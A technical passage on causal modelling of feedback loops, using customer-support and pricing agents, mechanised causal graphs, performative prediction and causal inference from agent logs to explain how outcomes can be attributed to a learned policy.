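Many physical systems have no rounds. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start from differential equations, which give the rate at which each variable changes. For the discount example, these could be

$$\frac{da}{dt} = k_a\,(0.5\,s + u - a), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = k_s\,(-0.8\,a + v - s),$$

where $k_a$ and $k_s$ are positive and determine how quickly each side adjusts. At equilibrium nothing changes any more, so both rates are zero, and the original two equations follow. The speeds have dropped out. Mooij and colleagues point out that quite different dynamics can therefore lead to the same structural causal model. Changing the policy's response to 1.5 shows how much this can hide. The step-by-step loop then swings ever more widely, but the continuous one still settles, because each side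 adjusts gradually and the other can react before it overshoots too far.

Setting the rates to zero also removes the information about which equation belongs to which variable. Mooij and colleagues restore it by labeling each equilibrium equation with the variable whose rate of change it came from. Without the labels, an analyst wouldn't know which equation to replace when intervening. In the discount example, the labels distinguish the true model from the one with the responses reversed.

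They model an intervention as an added force that pushes a variable toward a target value, and they let the force grow without limit until it overrides everything else that affects the variable. The intervention begins at time zero and never ends. Their main requirement is stability: the system must reach the same equilibrium from every starting point, both without the intervention and under it. Each variable must also settle on a unique value when the variables that affect it are held fixed. Under these conditions, intervening on the differential equations and waiting for the system to settle gives the same result as deriving the equilibrium model first and intervening on that.

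In their main example, several masses sit in a row between two walls, connected by springs and slowed by friction. If someone moves one mass and holds it there, the others vibrate for a while and come to rest in new positions. With identical springs, the equilibrium equation puts each mass halfway between its neighbors. The positions of neighboring masses are thus direct causes of each other.

Mooij and colleagues use the Lotka-Volterra model of predators and prey as an example of a loop that never settles. When there are many rabbits, the wolves multiply and eat them, then the wolves starve and the rabbits recover. Both numbers would stay constant at equilibrium, but if they start anywhere else with both species present, they circle around it forever. An equilibrium model would then describe a state that the animals never reach. Mooij and colleagues also consider an intervention that fixes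 the number of wolves, and say the rabbits then die out for almost any number of wolves. Their equation implies this only if there are enough wolves, and with fewer, the rabbits increase without limit.

### What can go wrong when a model has a loop

In a model without loops, solving the equations in order always gives exactly one solution. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) shows that a loop can break this property and several others. For example, the equations $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_2 = x_1$ have infinitely many solutions, but changing the first to $x_1 = x_2 + 1$ leaves none.

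An intervention can also leave a model that had one solution with none. Suppose a web service receives outside requests plus one automatic retry for each unit of traffic. A throttle blocks as many requests as there are retries, so the traffic equals the number of outside requests. If an engineer instead fixes the number of requests the throttle blocks, the traffic must equal itself plus the outside requests minus the blocked ones, which is impossible unless the outside and blocked requests are equal in number. In practice, the retries would pile up until the service failed. Bongers and colleagues give equations of this form and show that a further intervention can restore a solution.

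Loops also make it harder to leave variables out of a model. An analyst can always remove a variable from a model without loops by substituting its equation into the others, but in a model with loops this works only if the omitted variables have exactly one solution for any values of the remaining variables.

The arrows in a cyclic model's graph may not show every causal effect. In one example, the equation for $x_3$ is $x_3 = x_3$, which leaves its value open. The equation for $x_2$ can only be solved if $x_3$ equals $x_1$, and $x_4$ is a copy of $x_3$. Changing $x_1$ therefore changes $x_4$, although no path of arrows leads from $x_1$ to $x_4$.

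Another difficulty concerns d-separation, the standard rule for reading off a graph which variables must be independent. If A affects B and B affects C, for example, then A and C are independent once B is known. Bongers and colleagues test the rule on a loop with products in it:

$$x_3 = x_1 x_4 + e_3, \qquad x_4 = x_2 x_3 + e_4,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$, $e_3$ and $e_4$ are independent noise. By d-separation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ should be independent given $x_3$ and $x_4$, but they aren't. The reason is that the joint probability density contains the factor $|1 - x_1 x_2|$, which comes from solving the loop, and it doesn't split into one part for $x_1$ and another for $x_2$. In a linear loop the corresponding factor is a constant, and Spirtes proved that d-separation holds for linear loops with independent noise.

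A weaker rule, called σ-separation, applies to other loops. It amounts to replacing the equations of a loop with their solution, so that every variable in the loop depends directly on everything that enters it. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ then both affect $x_3$ and $x_4$, so we would not expect $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be independent once $x_3$ and $x_4$ are known.

Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if every subset of its equations has exactly one solution for that subset's variables, given the values of the others. All models without loops are simple, and so is the discount example. A simple model has exactly one distribution for observations, for every intervention and for every counterfactual. It stays simple when someone intervenes or leaves out variables, its arrows have their usual causal meaning, and it satisfies σ-separation. Several algorithms for finding causal graphs in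 data also work for simple models with little or no change. Because simplicity concerns only whether the equations have solutions, a model can be simple even if the process it describes never settles. The discount example is still simple with a response of 1.5, although its conversations never settle when they proceed in rounds.

### Loops between discrete choices

An agent often chooses among a few options instead of setting a number. Suppose two shops use pricing agents that choose a high or a low price. Agent A picks the opposite of B's price 90% of the time, and agent B copies A's price 90% of the time. Poole and Crowley study a loop with these probabilities. A structural causal model of this loop has four yes-or-no noise variables, two per agent, which determine how each agent would respond to a high price and to a low price. For some values of these variables, A picks the opposite of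 whatever B picks while B copies A, so no pair of prices is consistent with both agents' responses.

Such a draw would need to have probability zero. But if the four noise variables were independent, its probability would be $0.9^4$, or about 66%. Poole and Crowley prove more generally that the noise in a discrete model cannot be independent if some possible draw makes every value of a variable imply a different value of that same variable. The result doesn't extend to continuous variables, for which single points can have zero probability.

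They see three solutions: forbidding loops, letting the noise variables depend on each other, or interpreting the equations differently. Dependent noise can rule out the contradictions, but it may leave the probabilities undetermined. They prefer the third option and update the variables in turn. This produces a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, and the causal model describes the chain's long-run distribution.

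That distribution depends on the order of the turns. Suppose a monitoring program raises an alert 90% of the time when the two prices match and 10% of the time when they differ. If A moves, then B, then the monitor, the prices usually match, and the long-run chance of an alert is 82%. If B moves before A, the prices usually differ, and the chance of an alert is 18%. In both orders, each agent charges the high price half the time. Poole and Crowley also derive a limit on how much the order can matter in a network of this shape. With these probabilities, the limit is 80 percentage points, and the actual difference is 64.

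The pricing agents alternate in both versions, but the monitor sees a different agent move last in each. A log of prices taken at fixed times could show either pattern, or a mixture, depending on when each agent updates its price.

Unrolling the loop over time avoids the contradictions. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, use it to reason about actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. Most work on actual causation excludes loops because a loop can have several solutions with no clear way to choose among them. Gladyshev and colleagues start from given values and compute every variable at each step from the values at the previous step. If A always picks the opposite of B's price and B always copies A's, the prices cycle through all four combinations.

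An intervention in this framework must specify a time as well as a value. Gladyshev and colleagues give the example of a patient who recovers only after receiving a drug at two consecutive steps and then stays well. In one run, the patient gets the drug at steps 2, 4 and 5 and recovers at step 6. Under their equations, an extra dose at step 1 would have brought the recovery forward to step 3, but an extra dose at step 0 would have made no difference.

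Computing these counterfactuals doesn't settle which event was the cause. If two children each throw a rock at a bottle and either rock would break it, the bottle would have broken without the first child's throw, but that throw may still be what broke it. The model can show which rock arrived first only if it includes how long each one takes to reach the bottle. Gladyshev and colleagues therefore require every step to stand for a fixed amount of real time. They also limit each variable to a finite set of values and use deterministic equations, so the analyst has to supply the noise as an input if the agent samples its actions.

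### Choosing between unrolling and solving

Mooij and colleagues recommend differential equations when measurements are fast enough to follow a system's changes, and an equilibrium model when the system settles too quickly for that. In the discount example, the annoyance comes within 0.01 of its final value by the fifth round. The simultaneous equations suit a log with one entry per long conversation, while the unrolled model suits a log of every message. If many conversations end after two rounds, their logged final values match neither the first reaction nor the equilibrium. With a late parcel, for example, the logged annoyance would be 0.6, compared with 1 at the start and 0.71 at equilibrium.

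The regression result also depends on how quickly the noise changes and on what the log records. So far, $u$ and $v$ have stayed constant within each conversation. Suppose instead that both take new independent values in every round. The annoyance the agent reads is then independent of the current value of $u$, and regressing each discount on the annoyance just before it gives 0.5, the right answer. But if the log records only the average discount and average annoyance over each long conversation, these averages nearly satisfy the simultaneous equations, and regressing one on the other gives about −0.18 again for the same conversations.

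For an agent built on a language model, the harness can save the text of every call, so unrolling is usually possible. An equilibrium model suits a robot hand squeezing a sponge better, because the forces adjust to each other much faster than most logs record them.

It also matters whether an intervention continues. The table shows three ways to make a customer more annoyed, starting from a conversation where the discount and the annoyance are both at their usual levels.

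| What happens | First discount | Discount after the loop settles |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted customer stays at an annoyance of 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One message shows an annoyance of 1, then the customer reacts normally | 0.50 | 0 |
| A late parcel adds 1 to the annoyance throughout | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The equilibrium model covers the first and third rows. In the second row, the intervention ends after one round, so the discounts are 0.5, −0.2, 0.08 and so on, and the effect dies out. Only an unrolled model can represent this. In the framework of Gladyshev and colleagues, an intervention ends after one step by default, and an analyst who wants to hold a variable fixed has to repeat the intervention at every step.

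Replaying an agent's run with one edited message is an intervention of this short kind. If the loop settles back, the edit won't change the final outcome, even if the policy reacted strongly to the message. But many conversations don't settle back. If the edited message leads the agent to issue an irreversible refund, the conversation ends in a different state, much as the patient in the drug example stays well after recovering. The outcome then depends on the path the conversation took, so the analyst has to unroll the loop.

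## What in the causal model stands for the learned policy?

In the discount example, the policy appears as the number 0.5 in $a = 0.5\,s + u$, the equation that sets the discount. It is not a variable, unlike the discount and the customer's annoyance. Forcing the discount to a chosen value deletes the whole equation, including the policy, while swapping the policy changes only the number.

These interventions measure different effects. Suppose a parcel is very late, so $v = 2$, while $u = 0$. Under the actual policy, the discount settles at 0.71 and the annoyance at 1.43. If a tester holds the discount at zero, the annoyance is 2, so the discount lowered it by 0.57. If the tester instead installs a stingier policy with a response of 0.2, the annoyance settles at 1.72, so the actual policy lowered it by about 0.3 compared with the stingier one.

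The difference between forcing an action and swapping the policy matters more in a run with many steps. Forcing one action affects the rule only at that step, whereas swapping the policy changes the rule at every step, because the same weights produce every action. The swap therefore also changes how the agent reacts to the results of its own earlier actions.

### Giving the policy its own variable

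To intervene on a rule, the model needs a variable for it. Mechanized causal graphs supply one. In the version that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use, each ordinary variable $V$ has one extra cause, its mechanism variable $\tilde V$. The value of $\tilde V$ is a rule $m$ that gives the probabilities of $V$ for any values $\mathrm{pa}_V$ of its ordinary direct causes:

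$$\Pr(V = v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V,\ \tilde V = m) = m(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V).$$

For an agent's action, $m$ is the policy. For a customer's reply, it is how the customer reacts to offers, and for the result of a refund call, it is the tool's code.

Arrows can also run between mechanism variables. For example, if developers trained an agent with a particular refund tool, the tool's code influenced the policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) uses such arrows to distinguish interventions made before agents have settled on their policies from those made afterward. An earlier intervention, such as changing the refund tool and then retraining the agent, acts on a mechanism variable, and the policies can adapt to it. A later one, such as making one refund call fail during a run, acts on an ordinary variable and leaves the policies unchanged.

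### A test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the arrows between mechanisms to define an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm that sets prices is an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

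In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left.

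The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the grid repeatedly. An intervention on a mechanism applies in every trial, which lets the mouse learn from it. Once the mouse has finished learning, the experimenter works out its rule by watching many trials. An intervention on an ordinary variable, such as pushing the mouse to the left, happens in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning.

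The procedure for discovering agents starts by finding the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter holds every variable outside the pair fixed, changes one of the two and checks whether the other changes. This shows that the mouse's rule depends on both the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese.

The experimenter then checks which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no effects in the model to cut off, and the mouse keeps adapting to where the cheese is. Finally, if the experimenter makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the cheese either, which confirms that it was adapting because of its choice's expected effects.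 The procedure therefore labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every intervention. It can fail when these assumptions don't hold. For example, it merges a human and a robot assistant into one agent if they share a goal.

The answer also depends on which variables the modeler includes. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer that is meant to give correct readings. The procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and the correct reading as its goal. It labels the thermometer as the decision if the model omits the blueprint, and as the goal if the model omits the reading.

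### Networks with frozen weights

By this test, a network whose weights no longer change is generally not an agent. Kenton and colleagues compare it to a thermostat. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test. Similarly, reinforcement learning in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but not the finished policy.

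Some systems with frozen weights do adapt. *Zeva* (2026) describes a robot policy that keeps its parameters fixed but uses a record of what its movements did to guide later attempts. Similarly, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) points out that adding experience to a language model agent's context lets the agent use it on the next task without training. Suppose a fault makes the refund tool charge customers instead of paying them, and the support agent's context shows this happening. If the agent stops using the tool, its behavior has adapted to a change in what its actions do.

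Whether such an agent passes the test depends on what counts as its policy. The weights still map the whole context to an action by the same rule. But the rule that maps the customer's latest message to an action has changed, because the context now contains the bad experience. So the weights and the memory together can pass the test even if the weights alone do not. For attribution, it is simpler to define the policy by the weights alone and treat the memory as part of the environment. An analyst can then replace either one and keep the other.

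An analyst can still credit or blame the weights for an outcome when the system fails the test. The thermostat, for example, isn't an agent, but it still switches the altered heater on. The test is about how the policy would have changed in a different world. Attribution depends on how the outcome would have changed under a different policy, which an analyst can find out by swapping the weights, even if they are frozen.

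### Swapping the policy and the tools

Suppose a company updates its support agent's model and tools in the same week, and the share of conversations ending in a wrongful refund rises from 5% to 30%. To see how much of the increase is due to the new policy, testers run all four combinations of old and new model and tools on the same kinds of customer requests.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
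| Old policy | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| New policy | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The new policy adds 0.15 with the old tools and 0.20 with the new ones. The new tools add 0.05 with the old policy and 0.10 with the new one. The Shapley value averages each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes can be made, so it attributes 0.175 of the total 0.25 rise to the policy and 0.075 to the tools. It splits equally between them the 0.05 that appears only when both are new.

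These shares are less useful for choosing a repair. Going back to the old policy while keeping the new tools would lower the failure rate by 0.20, and going back to the old tools while keeping the new policy would lower it by 0.10. These reductions add up to more than the whole rise, just as the blame for the two lapses behind the bad refund added up to more than the whole.

The estimates also need enough runs. With 400 independent conversations for each combination, the standard error of each share is about 0.018, so a 95% confidence interval for the policy's share runs from 0.14 to 0.21. The extra 0.05 from combining the changes has a standard error of about 0.036, so this many conversations would be too few to show convincingly that the changes have an extra effect together.

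A swap also does not measure any effect the tools had on the policy through training. Suppose developers trained the new policy with the new tools, and the same training with the old tools would have produced a policy that fails in 8% of conversations with those tools. If the company had never changed the tools, the failure rate would have been 0.08, not the 0.20 in the table. Changing the tools raised the rate by 0.22 in total, of which 0.12 came from the effect on training. Measuring this effect requires retraining the model, which usually costs far more than a swap.

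### Copies that act at the same moment

Companies often run many copies of one policy at once. Suppose an analyst doesn't know which of two equally likely versions of a model the copies are using. In a certain situation, one version issues refunds 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Two copies, A and B, face this situation at the same moment in separate conversations, each with its own random draw. The analyst's probability that B issues a refund is 50%. Seeing A issue a refund raises it to 82%, because A's refund is evidence that both copies are using the version that refunds more often. If a tester forces A to issue a refund, the probability for B stays at 50%.

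The shared weights are a confounder here. MacDermott and colleagues draw such a graph for two agents with identical source code, in which the code affects each agent's policy and each policy affects that agent's action.

They also draw a second graph, in which changing one agent's policy changes the other's. This link comes from functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were choosing the output of its decision function wherever that function is used. If the function had a different output, every copy would act differently. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. They count causal dependence as a special case but exclude mere correlation. They also argue that subjunctive dependence doesn't require a common cause, since two species could independently develop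 the same decision theory.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why someone might want such a theory. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two copies of an agent will both defect if they follow causal decision theory, which considers only the causal effects of an action, but will both cooperate, and end up better off, if they follow functional decision theory. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that the two theories give the same advice when only the agent's own action depends on its decision function.

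The theory also covers predictions. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In MacDermott and colleagues' model, the prediction depends on the person's decision rule instead of the decision, so it can match the later choice without backward causation. The same explanation applies when a developer runs an agent in a simulator before releasing it. If the agent issues a refund in the simulator and again after release, both refunds come from the policy and neither causes the other.

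In a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent, functional decision theory tells a person who can see the million to leave the $1,000 behind. Critics find this absurd because the million is already there and taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more. Defenders reply that people who follow this rule usually find the million. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that these people receive about $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who would take both boxes.

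Functional decision theory has had little success among academic philosophers. William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* partly because academic philosophers had said so little about it in public. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and said he thought their account was wrong.

Another objection is that there may be no clear fact about whether two systems run the same function. Two copies with identical weights are an easy case, but it is harder to say what happens to the dependence if developers fine-tune one copy slightly, so that the two answer a few inputs differently. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to discover by experiment what would change if a function had a different output. Researchers can edit a file of weights and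 test the effects, but supposing that the same function gives a different output for the same input means supposing something logically impossible.

This dispute matters less for attribution than for decision theory. On both views, replacing the shared weights changes what both copies do, so an analyst can credit both outputs to the policy. The views differ on whether B's refund depends on A's. Forcing A to issue a refund does not affect B, but a defender of functional decision theory would expect this too, because forcing A changes one copy's action without changing the function.

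### When outputs become training data

Developers create a slower loop when they retrain a model on logs of its own conversations. Kenton and colleagues show how to represent such a process with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward. They first give each round its own policy variable, so that the reward in round 1 affects the policy in round 2, and then merge the rounds into a single policy that depends on how the rewards come about. The merged graph is enough to test whether the system is an agent. To assign credit, an analyst should keep a separate policy variable for each round, because in the merged graph the policy appears to cause itself.

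Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions influence what they predict. A bank may charge an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a default, for example, and the high rate makes a default more likely. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. In causal terms, it is the result of an intervention that sets the model's parameters to $\theta$. If $\ell$ measures the error, retraining gives

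$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta).$$

Each version minimizes the average error on the data that the previous version helped to produce.

Suppose a model predicts how often a customer will contact support each month. The company sends more follow-up messages to customers with high predictions, and these messages prompt further questions. The average number of contacts is 1 + 0.5 times the prediction. If the first version predicts 0, customers make 1 contact on average, so the next version predicts 1. Later versions predict 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. A model that predicts 2 is exactly right on average, and retraining doesn't change it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. But half of the 2 contacts are due to the model's own influence, and checking its accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this.

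The claim that half the contacts are due to the model assumes that having no model would be like having one that predicts 0. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues don't consider the case where no model is in use, so their framework cannot define the effect of deploying one. The company could measure this effect by turning the model off for some customers.

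Retraining converges in this example because each round halves the prediction's distance from 2. If the coefficient were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the predictions would go 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data can shift when the parameters change, $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the error can change, and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how strongly the error curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining keeps alternating between predicting 1 and 0.

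A stable model doesn't always have the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads for one type of coin is $0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$, and the model predicts $0.5 + \theta$. The stable model has $\theta = 0.25$ and correctly predicts a 75% chance of heads. The model with the lowest average squared error has $\theta = 1/3$. It predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%, but its error is 0.183, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. If developers select a system for low error after deployment, it could end up influencing outcomes in this way without anyone intending it.

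Even accurate predictions can be harmful. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how predictions influence the data, but shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. The bank's model might predict defaults accurately while causing some of them.

### Separating the model's influence from the rest

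Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows how to measure a model's influence from three successive versions. He assumes that the average outcome is a stable part, which doesn't depend on the model, plus $\beta$ times the prediction. (This $\beta$ is different from the one in the convergence condition.) If $f_t$ is the prediction of version $t$, then

$$\beta = \frac{f_{t+2} - f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1} - f_t}, \qquad \text{stable part} = f_{t+1} - \beta f_t.$$

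In the support example, the first three predictions are 0, 1 and 1.5. The formulas give $\beta = 0.5$ and a stable part of 1, so the analyst can calculate the stable prediction, 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, without waiting for retraining to converge.

The method requires nothing else to change between the versions. Suppose a faulty product raises the stable part from 1 to 1.2 before the second retraining. The predictions are then 0, 1 and 1.7, and the analyst gets $\beta = 0.7$ and a stable prediction of 3.3 instead of the correct 0.5 and 2.4. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the model's influence if conditions vary over time. Sampling error is another difficulty. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) observes that uncertainty in one round carries over into later rounds through the loop.

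*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a sampling feedback loop, in which a model's decisions make some groups rarer in later training data and may eventually remove them. For example, if a support agent refuses refunds to one type of customer, those customers may leave. Hardt's results still hold if such customers become rarer, but not if they disappear from the data.

Hardt also shows that retraining can converge when the model's influence is strong, if developers add a penalty for large predictions. With a coefficient of 1.5 and a suitable penalty, the predictions in the support example settle at 2 instead of growing without limit, but customers then make 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 contacts on average, twice the prediction. If the model's influence is equally strong on every customer, the method preserves the ranking of customers by the stable part. The ranking is useful for deciding whom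 to call first, but not for predicting how many calls to expect.

All these calculations assume that the data depend only on the latest model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also covers cases where the data depend on every model deployed so far. If customers remember how an earlier version treated them, that version still affects the current data, and an analyst who replaces only the current version will miss the earlier one's influence.

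Versions can also influence each other through the training data alone, without changing how customers behave. Hardt analyzes language models that developers train on a mixture of fresh data and text from the previous version. Suppose version 0 issues refunds 90% of the time in a certain situation, while human staff issue them 10% of the time. Each new version trains on equal amounts of data from the staff and the previous version. With unlimited data and perfect training, versions 1, 2 and 3 issue refunds 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Version 3's rate is still 10 percentage points above the staff's because of version 0's influence. If the developers used only model-generated data, the rate would stay at 90%. If they added equal amounts of new data from both sources each round but also kept all the old data, version 0's influence would fade more slowly.

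## What can the logs of a closed loop show?

Developers often train agents on logs of human experts, and the experts may know things that the logs leave out. For example, a support worker may refund a customer because of a phone call that nobody recorded. A model trained on such logs can wrongly treat a refund it issued itself as evidence that there was such a call, and an analyst reading the logs can make the same mistake.

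### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to have the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew. The model then has to choose a box itself. Since the expert opened each box half the time, the model picks one at random, say box 1, and predicts what it will find.

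Let $\Theta$ be the box with the prize, $A$ the box opened, and $O = 1$ if the prize is inside. If the model treats its own choice like one of the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\Theta = 1 \mid A = 1) = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12} = 1.$$

The 1 is the expert's probability of opening box 1 when the prize is there, and the 0 is the probability when it isn't. The model therefore assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had chosen box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

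The model chose without knowing where the prize was, so its choice is an intervention that replaces the expert's rule. It carries no information about the prize, and the probability for each location stays at one half:

$$P(O = 1 \mid do(A = 1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(O = 1 \mid \theta, A = 1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

The prize's location is a confounder in the records because it determined both the expert's choice and what was in the opened box.

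The mistake can persist even when the model receives the results of its actions. In a second example, Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for all five arms, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an expert's choice, its probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, because the evidence from the choice outweighs the evidence from the loss. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 8%.

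Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. When it treated them as evidence, it found the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a bad arm in the other two. In one of those, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times.

The error disappears if the model's observations include what the expert saw. When they include the prize's location, the model's choice of box adds no information about it, so both calculations give the same answer. The error is also small if the observations reveal most of the hidden information, for example if the customer's message describes the phone call. More records of the same kind don't reduce the error, because the expert finds the prize in all of them.

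A language model trained to predict human text has the same problem when it reads its own earlier output. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has usually seen the menu. If the model makes up the same sentence, it may later treat it as evidence about the menu. Ortega and colleagues point out that if developers add such text to the training data, retraining only confirms the model's mistakes.

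Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, requires an expert to be present during training. The agent predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the training penalizes the agent for giving that action a low probability. Recordings of the expert are not enough, because if the agent opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 can't be used instead, because the prize was in box 2 in that recording.

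An analyst who has only the expert's records might conclude that people find the prize whichever box they open. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that for any sequence of actions the recorded agent doesn't always take, there are two possible worlds that produce exactly the same logs but respond differently to that sequence. The worlds differ only in what the sequence would have led to in runs where the agent did something else, which the logs never show.

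### The policy's randomness as an experiment

The proof allows for causes that the log omits, such as the expert's knowledge of the prize. The logs of a language model agent can be more complete, because everything the model learns about the case during a run is in the text it reads. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can read the effects of an agent's actions from its logs under three assumptions. The logged history must determine everything the model reads at each step. The noise in the model's sampling must be independent of everything else that affects the run. The environment must be replayable, meaning that the action and the environment noise together determine what the agent observes.

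Suppose the support agent reads the same text in many conversations and sometimes refunds and sometimes refuses. The text is the same each time, so only the random draw can explain the difference. The draw has nothing to do with how difficult the customer is or with what happens later. It therefore assigns customers to refunds and refusals as a coin toss would in a trial. If $h_t$ is the history before step $t$ and $Y$ is the outcome,

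$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_t,\, do(A_t = a)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_t,\, A_t = a]$$

for every action $a$ that the policy sometimes takes after that history. The left side is the average outcome if someone forces the action. The right side is the average over the logged runs in which the agent chose it.

The comparison must be between runs with the same history. Suppose half the conversations start with a calm message and half with an angry one, and the company records how many customers it loses.

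| First message | Chance of a refund | Lost after a refund | Lost after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Angry | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Both together | 50% | 46% | 24% |

For each kind of first message, a refund reduces the chance of losing the customer by 10 percentage points. In the combined data, refunds seem to increase that chance by 22 points, because most refunds go to angry customers. To find the correct effect from the log, an analyst has to compare conversations with the same kind of first message.

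In real logs, the same text seldom appears twice once a conversation is under way. An analyst can group similar histories, but the comparison is biased again if the agent gives refunds to the angriest customers within the angry group. The analyst can also restore a saved history and let the agent continue from it many times. Neither method is possible with the log from the discount example, which has one entry per conversation and so lacks the history before each step. An analyst with that log needs something like the instrument used in that example.

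He and colleagues compare their method with studies of treatments that doctors adjust over time. In medicine, the hard part is showing that the records include everything that influenced the doctor's decisions. An agent's log can include everything that influenced its actions, but the agent may not vary those actions enough for a comparison.

### What breaks the experiment

Harnesses often shorten a long context by dropping or summarizing the older parts, which He and colleagues call compaction. They argue that information can then influence the action without being in the log. Suppose the customer threatened in an early message to leave. The model reads a summary that mentions the threat, but the log contains only the recent messages. The threat may lead to a refund and also predict that the customer will leave, so it is a confounder that the analyst can't see, and no reweighting of the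 log can correct for it.

Whether this problem arises depends on what the harness saves. If it stores the exact text of every call, including the summaries, the analyst still has everything the model read and can compare runs with the same shortened text. Alternatively, He et al. suggest having the harness randomly decide whether to compact the context at a chosen point, then measuring the effect. They didn't try this because compaction never occurred in their runs.

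A log of the agent's actions can't verify that the sampling noise is independent, so independence is an assumption about the software. That assumption would fail, for example, if a tester's program used the same random numbers to generate the agent's words and a simulated customer's mood. Refunds could then go mainly to customers in a good mood, even among conversations with identical histories.

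An environment that nobody can reproduce does little harm if the analyst already has many runs with the same history. Customers' moods can vary across those runs as long as they are independent of the agent's draw. But few histories have many runs, so the analyst usually needs to replay them, and nobody can restore the mood a customer was in before the agent's reply. A code repository is easy to reset. He et al. ran each of 100 logged actions three more times and got identical output every time.

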